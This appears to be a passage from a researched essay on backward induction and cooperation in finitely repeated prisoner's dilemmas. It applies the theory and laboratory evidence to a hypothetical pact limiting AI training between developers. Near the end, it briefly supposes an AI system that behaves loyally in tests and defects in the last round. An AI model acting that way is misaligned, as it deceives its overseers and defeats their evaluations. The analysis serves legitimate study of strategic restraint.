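Suppose both developers keep the pact in month 1. According to the proof, this can't happen if their rationality is common knowledge, so A has learned that at least one assumption is false. Yet in the proof, A still enters month 2 expecting B to breach in every remaining month. That expectation follows only from the assumptions that B's conduct has just called into question. Rosenthal raised this problem in 1981, when he asked whether a player who sees an unexpected move should ignore it.

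Several philosophers and economists used this question to attack backward induction. The game theorist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players would not necessarily keep following it after someone had departed from it. *Backward induction in games* (Rabinowicz, 2000) lists him among the critics who found the assumptions of backward induction implausible or even incoherent, along with Philip Reny, Cristina Bicchieri, and Pettit and Sugden, who wrote *The Backward Induction Paradox* (1989).

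The charge of incoherence is easiest to follow in a shorter game, Rosenthal's *centipede*. *The Power of Paradox* (Brandenburger, 2001) describes it with stacks of coins. Ann starts with two stacks, one worth $2 and the other $1. She can take the larger and leave Bob the smaller, or pass both to him, in which case an umpire adds $2 to the larger. Bob can then take $4 and leave Ann $1, or pass both back, in which case the umpire adds $2 to the smaller. Ann can then take $4 and leave Bob $3, or pass, which ends the game with $3 for her and $6 for Bob.

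On her second turn, Ann would take $4 because passing would leave her with $3. Bob would foresee this and take $4 on his turn, because passing would leave him with $3. Ann therefore takes $2 immediately. But if Bob knows everything Ann must know to reason this way, he also knows that he will never get a turn. If he does get one, he can't keep believing both that Ann is rational and that she knew what he would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* attributes this argument to Bicchieri and Reny. Reny later argued that common knowledge of rationality is consistent only in trivial games, where backward induction leads through every possible move.

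Other critics accept that the assumptions are coherent but deny that they determine what a surprised player should believe. If Ann passes, Bob might conclude that she made a single mistake, or that she will pass again. If he expects her to pass again, he does better to pass too, because he would then get $6.

Brandenburger shows that Ann might pass even if both players are rational and each believes that the other is. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob sees a 50 percent chance of her passing twice. Passing would then be worth an average of $4.50 to him, more than the $4 he could take, so she expects him to pass and plans to take $4 herself. In the example, she has misjudged him, and he takes the $4 and leaves her $1. Her plan was rational given her beliefs, which did not include the belief that Bob was sure of her rationality.

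A developer might exploit the same gap in the twelve-month pact. If A keeps the pact in month 1 and B breaches it, A loses only 1 point compared with breaching. If A's restraint persuades B to try restraint too, A gains 2 points in every month that both then keep the pact. The *Prisoner's Dilemma* article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics consider the standard assumptions self-defeating for this reason. The assumptions imply that A should always breach, but also that A could do better by appearing irrational.

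The game theorist Robert Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that players with common knowledge of rationality reach the backward-induction outcome in games of *perfect information*, where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. His assumption concerns what the players know before play starts, so they can ask what another player would rationally do if given a turn, even though they know that player won't get one. On this reading nobody is ever surprised, so nobody has to revise a belief.

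Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls the critics' argument unsound and offers a second proof that avoids the question of what players would do at turns they never get. It assumes common knowledge that players choose rationally at the turns they do get. If the latest turn the game could reach under this assumption came after Ann's first, the player who moved just before it would know that the game would end at the next turn and would earn more by ending it a turn earlier. A rational player would do so, and the game could not reach the later turn. Ann must therefore take the money immediately. Aumann notes that this weaker assumption works for the centipede but not for every game of perfect information.

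The logic of the 1995 theorem is not in doubt. Capretta proved it in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality* using Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. The remaining dispute is over whether the theorem's assumption describes rational players well once someone has made an unexpected move.

Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, found that the players need to know only that everyone will be rational at later moves, whether or not they think the earlier moves were rational. This removes the contradiction, since Bob can decide that Ann made a mistake on her first turn and still expect her to take the money on her second. The *Epistemic Foundations* article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that attitude as acceptable after one surprise but less convincing after many. In the pact, A would have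 to watch B keep its word for six months and still be certain that B would breach in the seventh.

The critics seem right about that case, and Aumann's theorem does not strictly cover the pact, because the developers choose at the same time each month. Both sides also expect real players to fall short of common knowledge of rationality. Brandenburger quotes Aumann calling it "an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice".

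Rosenthal uses a longer centipede game to show how quickly small doubts can add up. He supposes that everyone sees only a 90 percent chance that the last player will make the better choice. The player before can get 8 points by stopping and expects 7.3 by continuing. Because the difference is small, Rosenthal puts the chance that this player stops at 78 percent. The chance of continuing rises with each step back toward the first move and reaches 100 percent before getting there. Doubts about the end of the game can therefore protect cooperation at the beginning, but they protect it less in the last month of the pact, when breaching is better whatever A believes about B.

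### When the last month is worth more

The twelve-month pact has the same payoffs every month, which may be unrealistic for AI. If models become much more useful for research during the year, breaking a limit on training will bring a larger advantage in December than earlier in the year.

Suppose the reward for breaching alone rises by 1 point a month, from 5 in month 1 to 16 in month 12. A later breach leaves the other developer further behind, so its payoff for keeping the pact alone falls by 1 point a month, from 0 to −11. Each developer still gets 3 points if both keep the pact and 1 if both breach it. Every month is still a prisoner's dilemma and the pact still unravels in theory, but the parties have much more at stake at the end.

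| | Same table every month | Growing gains |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for breaching alone in month 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Payoff for keeping alone in month 12 | 0 | −11 |
| Gain from breaching in month 11 if the other will wait until month 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Penalty that makes keeping the better choice in month 12 | More than 2 | More than 13 |

With equal months, a developer that expects the other to breach in month 12 gains only 2 points by moving first in month 11, and it might not bother, since it would finish with 34 points if it waited. With growing gains, moving first adds 12 points, which is much harder to pass up. A penalty large enough to deter a breach in January would also be far too small by December. In Anthropic's fourteen-day wait, the gain from a breach shrinks over time, so even a small penalty could deter one on the last day.

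The numbers change again if nobody can undo a breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Philip Pettit's idea of a "foul dealer", whose breach leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Pettit's main example is disarmament, where a party that secretly keeps its weapons can subjugate those that gave theirs up. A developer that gained a decisive lead while its rival held back might be in a similar position.

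Suppose A alone breaches the pact in month 12 and gains a lead that B can't close for two years. Without the breach, both would race after the pact and get 1 point a month, or 24 each over the two years. With it, A gets 5 a month, or 120 in total, and B gets nothing. The final month then matters more to both developers than the 33 points each earned by keeping the pact for the first eleven.

If a developer could lock in such a lead at any time, it would be most tempted to do so in month 1, and the end date would hardly matter. More plausibly, its models would become capable enough to do this only partway through the pact. Suppose both developers know this will happen in month 9. A developer that breaches alone in that month need not fear retaliation in months 10 to 12, so month 9 becomes the last round in practice, and cooperation unravels backward from there.

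## When cooperation survives a known end date

Unravelling begins in month 12 because by then neither developer has anything to lose. Game theorists have found several ways to give them something to lose in that month while keeping the end date. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) shows that most of these work the same way. Cooperation can last through a repeated game of any length if the parties still face a large enough threat at the end. That threat can be small compared with what is at stake earlier, because it only has to prevent breach in the last few rounds. Before then, the parties can threaten each other with the loss of the pact.

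### A partner who might be loyal

Suppose A isn't sure what kind of partner B is. With probability p, B is loyal, meaning it keeps the pact until A breaches and then breaches every month from then on. Otherwise, B breaches every month from the start.

A can find out whether B is loyal by keeping the pact for one month. If B breaches, A gets 0 points that month instead of the 1 it would have got by breaching too. If B keeps the pact, A knows that B is loyal, and A does best by keeping the pact until the last month and breaching then. With n months left, that earns A 3(n − 1) + 5 points from a loyal partner, which is 2(n − 1) more than the 5 + (n − 1) it would earn by breaching from the start. If p is the probability that B is loyal, the test is worth making when p × 2(n − 1) is at least 1 − p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/(2n − 1).

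| Months left | Chance of loyalty that makes keeping worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 6 | 9% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 24 | 2% |

If a disloyal B would breach every month, then with a year to go, A should keep the pact even if it is 95 percent sure that B is disloyal. But a disloyal B would do better to pass for loyal and breach late, which makes A's decision harder.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied a partner who does this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Suppose B, in the pact, is either loyal or rational. A rational B will breach in month 12, and also in month 11, since nothing it does in month 11 can change what A does in month 12. In month 10, though, it has a reason to wait. Breaching at once earns it 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over the last three months, while waiting until month 11 earns 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.

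A can foresee that a rational B will breach in month 11, and may want to breach first. If A breaches in month 10, it gets 7 points over the last three months. If A waits until month 12 to breach, it gets 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 points if B is loyal, but only 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 if B is rational. Waiting is better if A thinks the chance that B is loyal is more than three in seven, or about 43 percent. With that much trust, both developers can keep the pact for ten months.

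When A trusts B less, a rational B can't commit to breaching in a particular month. If A expected a breach in month 9, B could comply that month, convince A that it was loyal, and breach in month 11 instead. B therefore has to breach with some probability each month near the end, and A's trust grows each month that B complies.

Kreps and colleagues gave their possibly loyal player a slightly different habit, *tit-for-tat*, which is to keep in the first round and then copy whatever the other player did in the round before. They found the play near the end too complex to present in full, so they proved a limit on how early breach can start. A player who breaches without provocation shows that it isn't playing tit-for-tat. Both players then know they face a rational opponent, and backward induction makes them breach in every remaining round. The loss from being found out grows with the number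 of rounds left, but the gain from a breach doesn't. With enough rounds left, a rational player therefore behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player.

For the pact's payoffs, the formula from Kreps and colleagues limits breach to roughly the last 3 + 6/p months, where p is the chance that a party plays tit-for-tat. The limit applies to any equilibrium with no alternative that would be better for one party and no worse for the other. If p is 10 percent, the limit is 63 months, however long the pact lasts. A 1,200-month pact would therefore hold for at least 1,137 months, but the formula guarantees no cooperation in a 12-month pact. Kreps and colleagues warn that the limit is loose. In one of their examples, where a player is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula allows for breach in the last ten rounds, although breach should occur only in the last one.

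Cooperation can survive even when A knows that B is rational, as long as B doesn't know that A knows. B will act loyal in the hope of fooling A, and A will act fooled because it profits from B's restraint. Kreps and colleagues show that adding more layers of knowledge about what the other party knows doesn't change the result, provided that B's rationality never becomes common knowledge.

While the end date is far off, loyal and rational partners behave identically, so A learns nothing about B's loyalty from B's record of good conduct. After five years of restraint by B, A's estimate of B's loyalty is the same as on the first day.

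The result also depends on what A suspects. Kreps and colleagues tried a milder doubt, in which a player might prefer mutual restraint to taking advantage of it. This doubt can sustain cooperation only if each player has it about the other, and even then breach in every round remains an equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna showed that other doubts can support almost any outcome, good or bad, and that the irrational player needs to be irrational only towards the end. Reputation can thus explain restraint after the fact, but to predict it we would need to know what the parties suspect about each other, which they have reasons to hide.

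### A vote after month 12

The stage game has only one equilibrium, so the developers can't reward good conduct in month 12 or punish bad conduct. A further decision with two possible equilibria would let them do both. Suppose they vote after month 12 on whether to renew the pact, with these payoffs:

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
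| **A refuses** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each developer will sign if it expects the other to sign, and refuse if it expects the other to refuse. They can therefore agree in advance to sign if nobody has breached and refuse otherwise. In month 12, keeping the pact then brings 3 + 4 = 7 points, while breaching brings 5 + 1 = 6, so both keep it and the unravelling never starts. Each developer gets 40 points over the whole pact.

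This works only if the renewal is worth more than 3 points. If the payoff for breaching alone rose every month until it reached 16, as in the earlier example, the renewal would have to be worth more than 14.

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proved a much more general result. Under weak conditions, a long enough repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium whose average payoffs come as close as you like to any that are feasible and *individually rational*, meaning that no player gets less than it could secure against the others' worst efforts. The main condition is that each player must have two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game. A prisoner's dilemma fails this condition because it has only one equilibrium, but the vote adds a second. Such results are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the original version, for games without an end, before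 anyone published it.

The weak point comes after a breach. Suppose A breaches in month 12 while B keeps the pact. B is angry, but the vote hasn't happened yet, and each developer would get 3 points more by signing than by refusing. A can propose that they sign anyway. If B agrees, A earns 5 + 4 = 9 points, more than the 7 it would have earned by keeping the pact.

Unlike the regulator's threat to enforce against its last licensee, the threat to refuse is credible, because B does best by refusing if it expects A to refuse. The threat fails only if the two can talk and change their expectations together. If they can always do this, they will renew the pact whatever happened earlier. The vote then doesn't affect what they do in month 12, and the pact unravels as before. Each developer gets 16 points, 12 from a year of breaches and 4 from the renewal.

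In *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (1993), Benoit and Krishna asked which average payoffs survive renegotiation as the game gets longer. They found that either a single outcome survives, or a connected range of outcomes in which neither party can gain without the other losing. This suggests that parties can protect a punishment from renegotiation by designing it to benefit the party that did not breach.

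Their 1998 paper describes a device that can do this. The parties pay into a joint account, which here will hold 8 points at the end. Each then names a way to divide the points, and they receive them only if they name the same one. They could agree to take 4 each if both have kept the pact, and to give all 8 to the injured party if one has breached it. Keeping the pact in month 12 then brings 3 + 4 = 7 points, and breaching it brings only 5. The injured party has no reason to forgive a breach, because it would have to give up 4 points to do so.

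The breaching party might still refuse to name the agreed division, since it gets nothing either way. Leaving it 1 point would give it a reason to name that division, and breaching would still bring only 6. A harder problem is that each developer would now profit if the other appeared to have breached. In the pact, both can see what happened every month, but real developers would need someone they both trusted to decide whether a breach had occurred.

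The amount at stake can be small. Benoît and Krishna suggest that the gold watch some companies give retiring employees, though worth little compared with a lifetime's wages, may be worth about enough to keep them honest in their last weeks.

### A last month that nobody can name

Now suppose the pact has no fixed end. After each month it continues with probability q, the continuation probability, and otherwise stops for good. Each developer plans to keep the pact until the other breaches, and then to breach every month after that.

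A developer that breaches gains 2 points at once but loses 2 points in every later month, because both developers then get 1 point instead of 3. Breaching therefore brings no net gain if the developer expects at least one more month on average. With a continuation probability of q, the expected number of further months is q/(1 − q), so restraint can last if q is 0.5 or higher.

Cooperation can survive a random end date even when the monthly continuation probability is as low as 0.5, which gives the pact an average length of two months. If the average length is twelve months, the continuation probability is about 0.92, and a party that breached would gain 2 points and lose an expected 22. In theory, a pact with a fixed length of 1,200 months unravels, while one with a random end can survive even if it will probably be over within a few months.

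In theory, as the shopkeeper example showed, an uncertain end date doesn't help sustain cooperation if everyone knows an upper limit. In *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments*, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) ran games lasting 7 to 17 rounds and let players choose not to learn the exact number. The players knew the range, so by backward induction they should still breach from the first round.

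Cooperation can also fail when the continuation probability falls over time. Benoît and Krishna show that if it declines towards zero, the only equilibrium in a game like the pact is constant breach, even though no round is certain to be the last. In another of their examples, the probability falls towards 0.5 without reaching it. The players get 2 points each if both keep the pact and nothing if both breach. Players who expect the game to last long enough can sustain restraint if breaching alone gives a player 4 points, but not if it gives 5, however slowly the probability falls.

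This matters for AI because developers may think each new generation of models is more likely than the last to make cooperation irrelevant. If so, they will expect the pact's chance of surviving another month to keep falling, and restraint can unravel even if the pact has no written end date.

Even slight uncertainty about the last round can allow cooperation, because the proof of unravelling needs that round to be common knowledge. *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (Neyman, 1999) shows this with players who always know the length of the game to within a fixed number of rounds. Almost always they know it exactly, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for a number of levels equal to a small fraction of the game's length. In a game of 1,200 rounds, with the fraction set at 1 percent, that would be twelve levels, while backward induction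 to the first round would need more than a thousand. This gap makes cooperation possible in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players were never wrong by more than one round, but the result covered only Nash equilibria.

Suppose, for example, that two developers each hear privately when their pact will end. One hears the true month and the other hears the month before it, and neither knows which of them is right. Each plans to keep the pact until the month it heard and to breach it then.

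A hears "month 12", so it knows that the pact ends in month 12 or month 13. If A keeps the pact in month 11, its payoff depends on what B heard. If B heard 11, B will breach in month 11, and A will get 0 that month and 1 in month 12. If B heard 13, B will keep the pact through month 12, and A will get 3 in month 11, 5 by breaching in month 12, and 1 in month 13. If A thinks the two cases equally likely, keeping the pact in month 11 is worth an average of 5 points, while breaching is worth 4.5. Keeping is also better in every earlier month, so if the true end is month 12, both developers keep the pact for ten months.

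A and B each know the end date to within a month, but no upper limit on it is common knowledge between them. A heard 12 months, so A must allow that B heard 13. If B did hear 13, B must allow that A heard 14, and so on without limit.

The drawback is that the developers must not share what they know about the end date. If they do, the date becomes common knowledge and the pact can unravel. A date written into an agreement is already common knowledge, so Neyman's result is more useful for agreements that end when a condition is met, where each side has its own information about how close that condition is.

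### Parties that settle for nearly the best

A developer in the pact can gain at most 2 points over steady restraint, by breaching in month 12. That averages a sixth of a point a month over the year, and a company with other concerns might not bother.

Roy Radner made this idea precise in 1980 in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. In an *epsilon-equilibrium*, nobody can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing plans. Radner showed that firms that settle for a nearly best reply to their rivals can sustain a cartel for much of a long but finite period.

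Benoît and Krishna discuss two ways to measure that small amount, and each has a flaw. If a party ignores small gains in its monthly average, it may be ignoring a lot in total. A tenth of a point a month comes to 120 points over 1,200 months. If it ignores small gains in its total, the amount may be large compared with what it has left to earn near the end. In month 12, a gain of 2 points would raise a developer's remaining income from 3 to 5, which a company that watches its profits seems unlikely to overlook.

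The objection is much weaker if the parties can vary how much they restrain themselves. Benoît and Krishna report a 1988 theorem by Chou and Geanakoplos that any tolerance above zero is enough to sustain cooperation when choices vary continuously and the one-round equilibrium is wasteful.

Suppose two developers each choose, each month, how far to hold back. A developer that holds back by an amount r loses r² points, and the other gains r points. If each chose alone, neither would hold back at all. Their best joint choice is to hold back by 0.5 each. Suppose also that neither will break the agreement for a total gain of 0.01 points or less.

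| | Months 1 to 10 | Month 11 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds back by | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Immediate gain from not holding back | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Later loss if the agreement then collapses | 0.31 or more | 0.09 | 0 |

In month 12 the parties can ask very little of each other, but even that is worth 0.09 points to each. Fear of losing it lets them ask for more in month 11, and fear of losing the gains from both months supports full restraint in month 10. A forfeit of a hundredth of a point would have the same effect as the tolerance. Benoît and Krishna make a similar point about firms in a standard model of competition, which could sustain a cartel if they had "a penny to split at the end".

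Limits on AI training are well suited to gradual loosening, because computing power can be capped at any level. If a pact raised its cap gradually over its final months, each developer would have less to gain by breaching it late. This would not help if the dangerous step were all or nothing, such as releasing a model's weights.

### Plans too complicated to carry out

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) shows that cooperation can also be justified when players want as many points as possible but can carry out only plans of limited complexity. Neither player needs to be uncertain about the other's character.

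He measures complexity with a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the other player's move determines the next state. The strategy "keep the agreement until the other player breaches, then breach for good" needs two states. Adding "and breach in month 12 regardless" raises that to twelve, because the machine has to count the months.

Suppose neither developer can follow a plan with more than eleven states. The latest either can plan to breach against a partner that has kept the pact is month 11, which earns 30 + 5 + 1 = 36 points. Keeping the pact all year also earns 36. Neither can do better by breaching, so both can keep the pact to the last day.

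In longer games, the players can cooperate even if they have more than enough states to count to the end. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that in a long enough game, average payoffs can come close to those of full cooperation if the number of states lies between a small power of the game's length, such as its square root, and a large one, such as its square. The equilibria work by giving the players so much else to keep track of that they have no states left for counting. The effect disappears if the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the game, though even then the number of possible plans is far larger. Neyman notes that for a hundred rounds, the number of plans has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

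The assumption that limited reasoning keeps parties from tracking the time left fits organizations poorly, because a company can use a calendar. Limits on reasoning may still matter where the end depends on something harder to track than a date.

### What developers, states and AI systems can use

Frontier developers can use most of these methods, but with difficulty. They deal with each other often enough to have reputations, but the model of Kreps and colleagues suggests that a rival's good record is weak evidence of what it will do near the end. The prospect of a renewal they both want would help, but they would be under commercial pressure to overlook a late breach. The most promising option is probably a limit that loosens gradually, backed by a small penalty that goes to the injured party.

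States usually outlive their treaties and have many dealings with each other, so renewal matters more to them. START I required the parties to meet a year before it expired to discuss an extension, which gave each side something to protect while the treaty was in force. A state's leaders may not last as long. A president who leaves office before the renewal has less to lose if it fails, so that president's incentive to cooperate weakens before the treaty's last month.

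The developer of an AI system has an unusual advantage because it can decide what the system knows about the end date. Suppose the developer knows which month will be the last and the system doesn't. The developer will keep its side until that month and then breach, and the system can foresee this. Under the pact's payoffs, the system should still keep its side if it thinks each month has at least a 64 percent chance of being followed by another. This threshold is a little higher than the 50 percent needed when neither side knows the end date.

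An arrangement that depends on the developer hiding the end date and breaking its word at the end can't support a promise the developer means to keep. It also fails if the system works out the date. Relying on reputation is difficult for a different reason: developers judge an AI system largely by how it behaves in tests, and a system waiting until the last round to defect would behave just like a loyal one until then.

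All of this assumes that a party which breaches still has something to lose afterwards. If a breach decides the contest permanently, for example by giving a developer a lead that nobody can close, reputation and the prospect of renewal offer no protection, because the winner no longer needs its partner's trust or agreement to renew. The gain is then large enough that a developer would notice it without reasoning about the end date.

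An uncertain end date can still help sustain cooperation, but only if the pact is worth more than the gain from breaching it. Suppose a decisive breach is worth 120 points, as in the earlier example. A pact that yields 3 points a month is worth that much only if it is expected to last 40 months on average, which means a monthly continuation probability of 0.975. Even then, if A sees a 1 percent chance each month that B will breach first and leave it with nothing, the pact's value to A falls from 120 points to about 85. A would then do better to breach immediately, and B can make the same calculation.

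## What people do as an end date approaches

In theory, the twelve-month pact could fail in month 1, fail in month 10 or hold until the last day, depending on what the parties believe about each other. Economists have studied what people actually do by paying subjects, mostly students, to play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. Each *game* is a series of rounds with the same partner. Cooperation usually falls in the last rounds, which is called an *end-game effect*. Researchers have disagreed about whether the fall starts earlier as players gain experience.

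### Two experiments that disagreed

Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had people play 25 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting ten rounds and with a new partner. Their 1986 article describes a pattern in which both players cooperated in the early rounds until one stopped, and then neither cooperated for the rest of the game. This pattern occurred in 17.8 percent of the first five games and 95.6 percent of the last five, according to the literature review in Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel's *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017).

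Selten and Stoecker also estimated when each player intended to breach. The average fell from round 9.2 in game 13 to round 7.4 in game 25, or about one round earlier every six or seven games. These averages are uncertain because when a player's partner breached first, the researchers had to infer the player's intention from written comments and stated expectations, and they could do this for different players in each game. They also left open whether the intended breach would ever move back to round 1.

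Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), found the opposite trend, with players breaching later in the game as they gained experience. Everyone in their experiment made 200 choices. One group played 20 games of ten rounds, keeping the same partner throughout each game. A second group changed partners after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Two more groups played ten-round games in which the partner might be a computer playing tit-for-tat, with a 50 percent chance in one group and a 0.1 percent chance in the other.

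Andreoni and Miller included the computers to test the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, and the results supported it. People cooperated most when they had an even chance of facing the computer, and least when they changed partners every round. By the end of the session, in all three groups with ten-round games, more than 60 percent of players cooperated in round 1 and fewer than 10 percent in round 10. Players who changed partners every round still cooperated occasionally after 200 rounds, which Andreoni and Miller took as a sign that some people are simply altruistic.

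But players seemed to breach later as they gained experience. In the group that played ten-round games without computers, which had only 14 players, the first breach came on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

### What the averages hid

The two results are compatible. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses the raw data from five earlier experiments with 340 players, including Andreoni and Miller's, and reports a new experiment in which most players played 30 games.

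The new experiment had four versions, with games of four or eight rounds and payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. In every version, players got 51 points each if both cooperated and 39 each if both breached. In the easy versions, a player who breached alone got 63 and left the partner 22. In the difficult ones, those payoffs were 87 and 5.

These differences mattered a great deal, although in theory they should not have, because constant breach is the only equilibrium in all four versions. Embrey and colleagues could predict much of the variation from a single number, which we can call the trust needed. It is the chance that the partner is loyal, in the earlier sense, at which cooperating until the partner breaches earns as much as breaching throughout.

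The trust needed is *l* / (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*), where *H* is the number of rounds, *g* is the extra gain from breaching against a cooperator, and *l* is the loss from cooperating against someone who breaches. The payoffs are rescaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual breach 0. As before, the trust needed falls as the game gets longer. For the twelve-month pact, it is 1 in 21, or about 5 percent, slightly above the earlier 4 percent because this player doesn't plan to breach in the last month.

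| | Difficult, 4 rounds | Difficult, 8 rounds | Easy, 4 rounds | Easy, 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust needed | 100% | 41% | 41% | 19% |
| Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | 29% | 49% | 49% | 80% |
| Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | 20% | 57% | 45% | 88% |
| Cooperation in the last round, games 16–30 | 3% | 4% | 4% | 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the two middle versions would need the same trust, although one has eight rounds and the other four. The difference in cooperation at the start was not statistically significant. The eight-round version should have produced more if, as many researchers had assumed, people cooperate more in long games mainly because they struggle to reason backward through so many rounds. A longer pact therefore seems to help mainly by making cooperation worth more, and negotiators could get a similar benefit by reducing what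 the victim of a breach would lose.

In the easy eight-round games, the average round of first breach was 5.3 in both halves of the experiment, because players were learning two things that had opposite effects on it. One was to follow a *threshold strategy*, which means cooperating up to a chosen round unless the partner breaches first, and then breaching for good. Beginners often breached early and then tried to cooperate again, but the share of play that fitted a threshold strategy rose from 57 percent in the first game to 89 percent in the last. This removed many early breaches and so raised the average.

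Players also chose earlier thresholds as they gradually learned that the best reply to a partner who will breach in round 7 is to breach in round 6. Excluding games in which cooperation failed in round 1, the most common round for it to break down moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

A researcher's conclusion could therefore depend on when the session ended. Cooperation over all rounds of the easy eight-round games was 48 percent in game 1, 61 percent in game 8 and 52 percent in game 30. Someone who stopped after game 8 would have reported that people learn to cooperate. Andreoni and Miller's players played 20 games, and their cooperation in round 1 was still rising when the session ended, even though their cooperation in the last round had already collapsed.

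To estimate how cooperation would change over the long run, Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player's choices and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation declined so slowly that it could remain above 80 percent in round 1 even after a great deal of experience. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10 percent. When the simulated players from the easy version faced the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10 percent within 50 games, so the payoffs explain the difference better than the players' characters do.

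Cooperation between real players may stop unravelling altogether. Mao and colleagues (2017) recruited 94 people online to play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. As Embrey and colleagues describe it, players breached earlier in the game as they gained experience, but the timing had mostly settled by the end of the first week. About 40 percent of the players never breached first, even when this cost them a significant amount of money. When such people are among the players, it makes sense for everyone else to cooperate early in the game.

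### When the last round is unclear

If cooperation breaks down because players know which round is last, hiding or randomizing the last round should help. Normann and Wallace tested this with 80 students in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (2004; journal version 2012). Each pair played one game of at least 22 rounds, and the four groups differed only in what they knew about the ending.

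| What players knew | Cooperation, rounds 1–22 | Cooperation, rounds 1–19 |
|---|---|---|
| The game lasts 22 rounds | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| The game lasts at least 22 rounds | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| After round 22, a 1 in 6 chance of each further round | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| After round 22, a 5 in 6 chance of each further round | 61.3% | 62.4% |

Cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds when players knew when the game would end, and the other groups had no comparable fall. Normann and Wallace found no significant difference in average cooperation between the groups, but this is weak evidence that the ending makes no difference, because each group had only ten pairs and the pairs varied widely. Among those who knew the end, one pair cooperated in all 22 rounds, while another made only one cooperative choice between the two players. A sample like that could easily miss a real gap of nearly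 20 points.

The students also had no chance to learn from an earlier game. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, Dal Bó (2002) had people play repeatedly and compared games that ended at random with games of the same expected length that had a fixed number of rounds. Cooperation in the first round was much higher when the ending was random. In the fixed games, which lasted two or four rounds at most, overall cooperation declined with experience. So beginners may treat the two kinds of ending alike until the last few rounds, but treat them differently once they have seen a few games end.

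Some people try to guess the last round even when a game ends at random. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play against a computer that cooperated until they breached and then breached for good. The players knew this strategy and the probability that the game would continue after each round, which stayed the same throughout each game. So if cooperating was the best choice in round 1, it was also the best choice in every later round. A substantial minority nevertheless cooperated for a while and then breached in a round that they apparently guessed would be the last. Duffy and colleagues call this "end-timing", and it became more common as players gained experience.

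One possible explanation is that players felt the end was "due" after a long run, as gamblers do. Developers who expect superintelligence to make their pact irrelevant would have better reason to feel this way.

Another approach is to tell the players about the end without making it common knowledge. In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke, 2012), one player heard the true number of rounds and the other heard a number five lower. Neither knew which they had heard, so a player who heard 10 knew only that the game would last 10 or 15 rounds. Cooperating until the second-last round is an equilibrium of this game, and so is breaching throughout.

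Many players kept cooperating past the round number they had been told, when they knew exactly when the game would end. A player who had been told 10 and reached round 11 could be certain the game would last 15 rounds, but their partner, who had been told 15, still had to allow for 20. This fits Neyman's result that cooperation can survive when the end date is not common knowledge.

### Why cooperation collapses at the end

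A player who breaches in the last round may have been cooperating only for future rewards, or may be willing to cooperate to the end but expect to be betrayed. These two explanations look identical in ordinary experiments, but Reuben and Suetens (2011) found a way to tell them apart in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*.

In each pair, one player moved first and the other responded. Every round had a 40 percent chance of being the last. Before learning whether a round was the last, both players said what they would do if it was and if it wasn't. The second mover also gave separate answers for a first mover who cooperated and one who breached, so those answers did not depend on guessing what the first mover would do.

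A third of the second movers' plans were to cooperate strategically, by returning cooperation in ordinary rounds but breaching in the last one. Only 6 percent were to return cooperation in every round and refuse it to a partner who breached. Another 5 percent were to always cooperate, and 44 percent were to always breach. The strategic plans produced 57 percent of second movers' cooperation. This may be an underestimate, because each person played only one game and experienced players tend to be more strategic.

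Cooperation fell by about 33 percentage points between ordinary and last rounds. Reuben and Suetens attribute 18.6 of these points to first movers who expected their partner to betray them and 13.6 to second movers who no longer had future cooperation to protect. Second movers reacting to their partner's breach accounted for less than one point.

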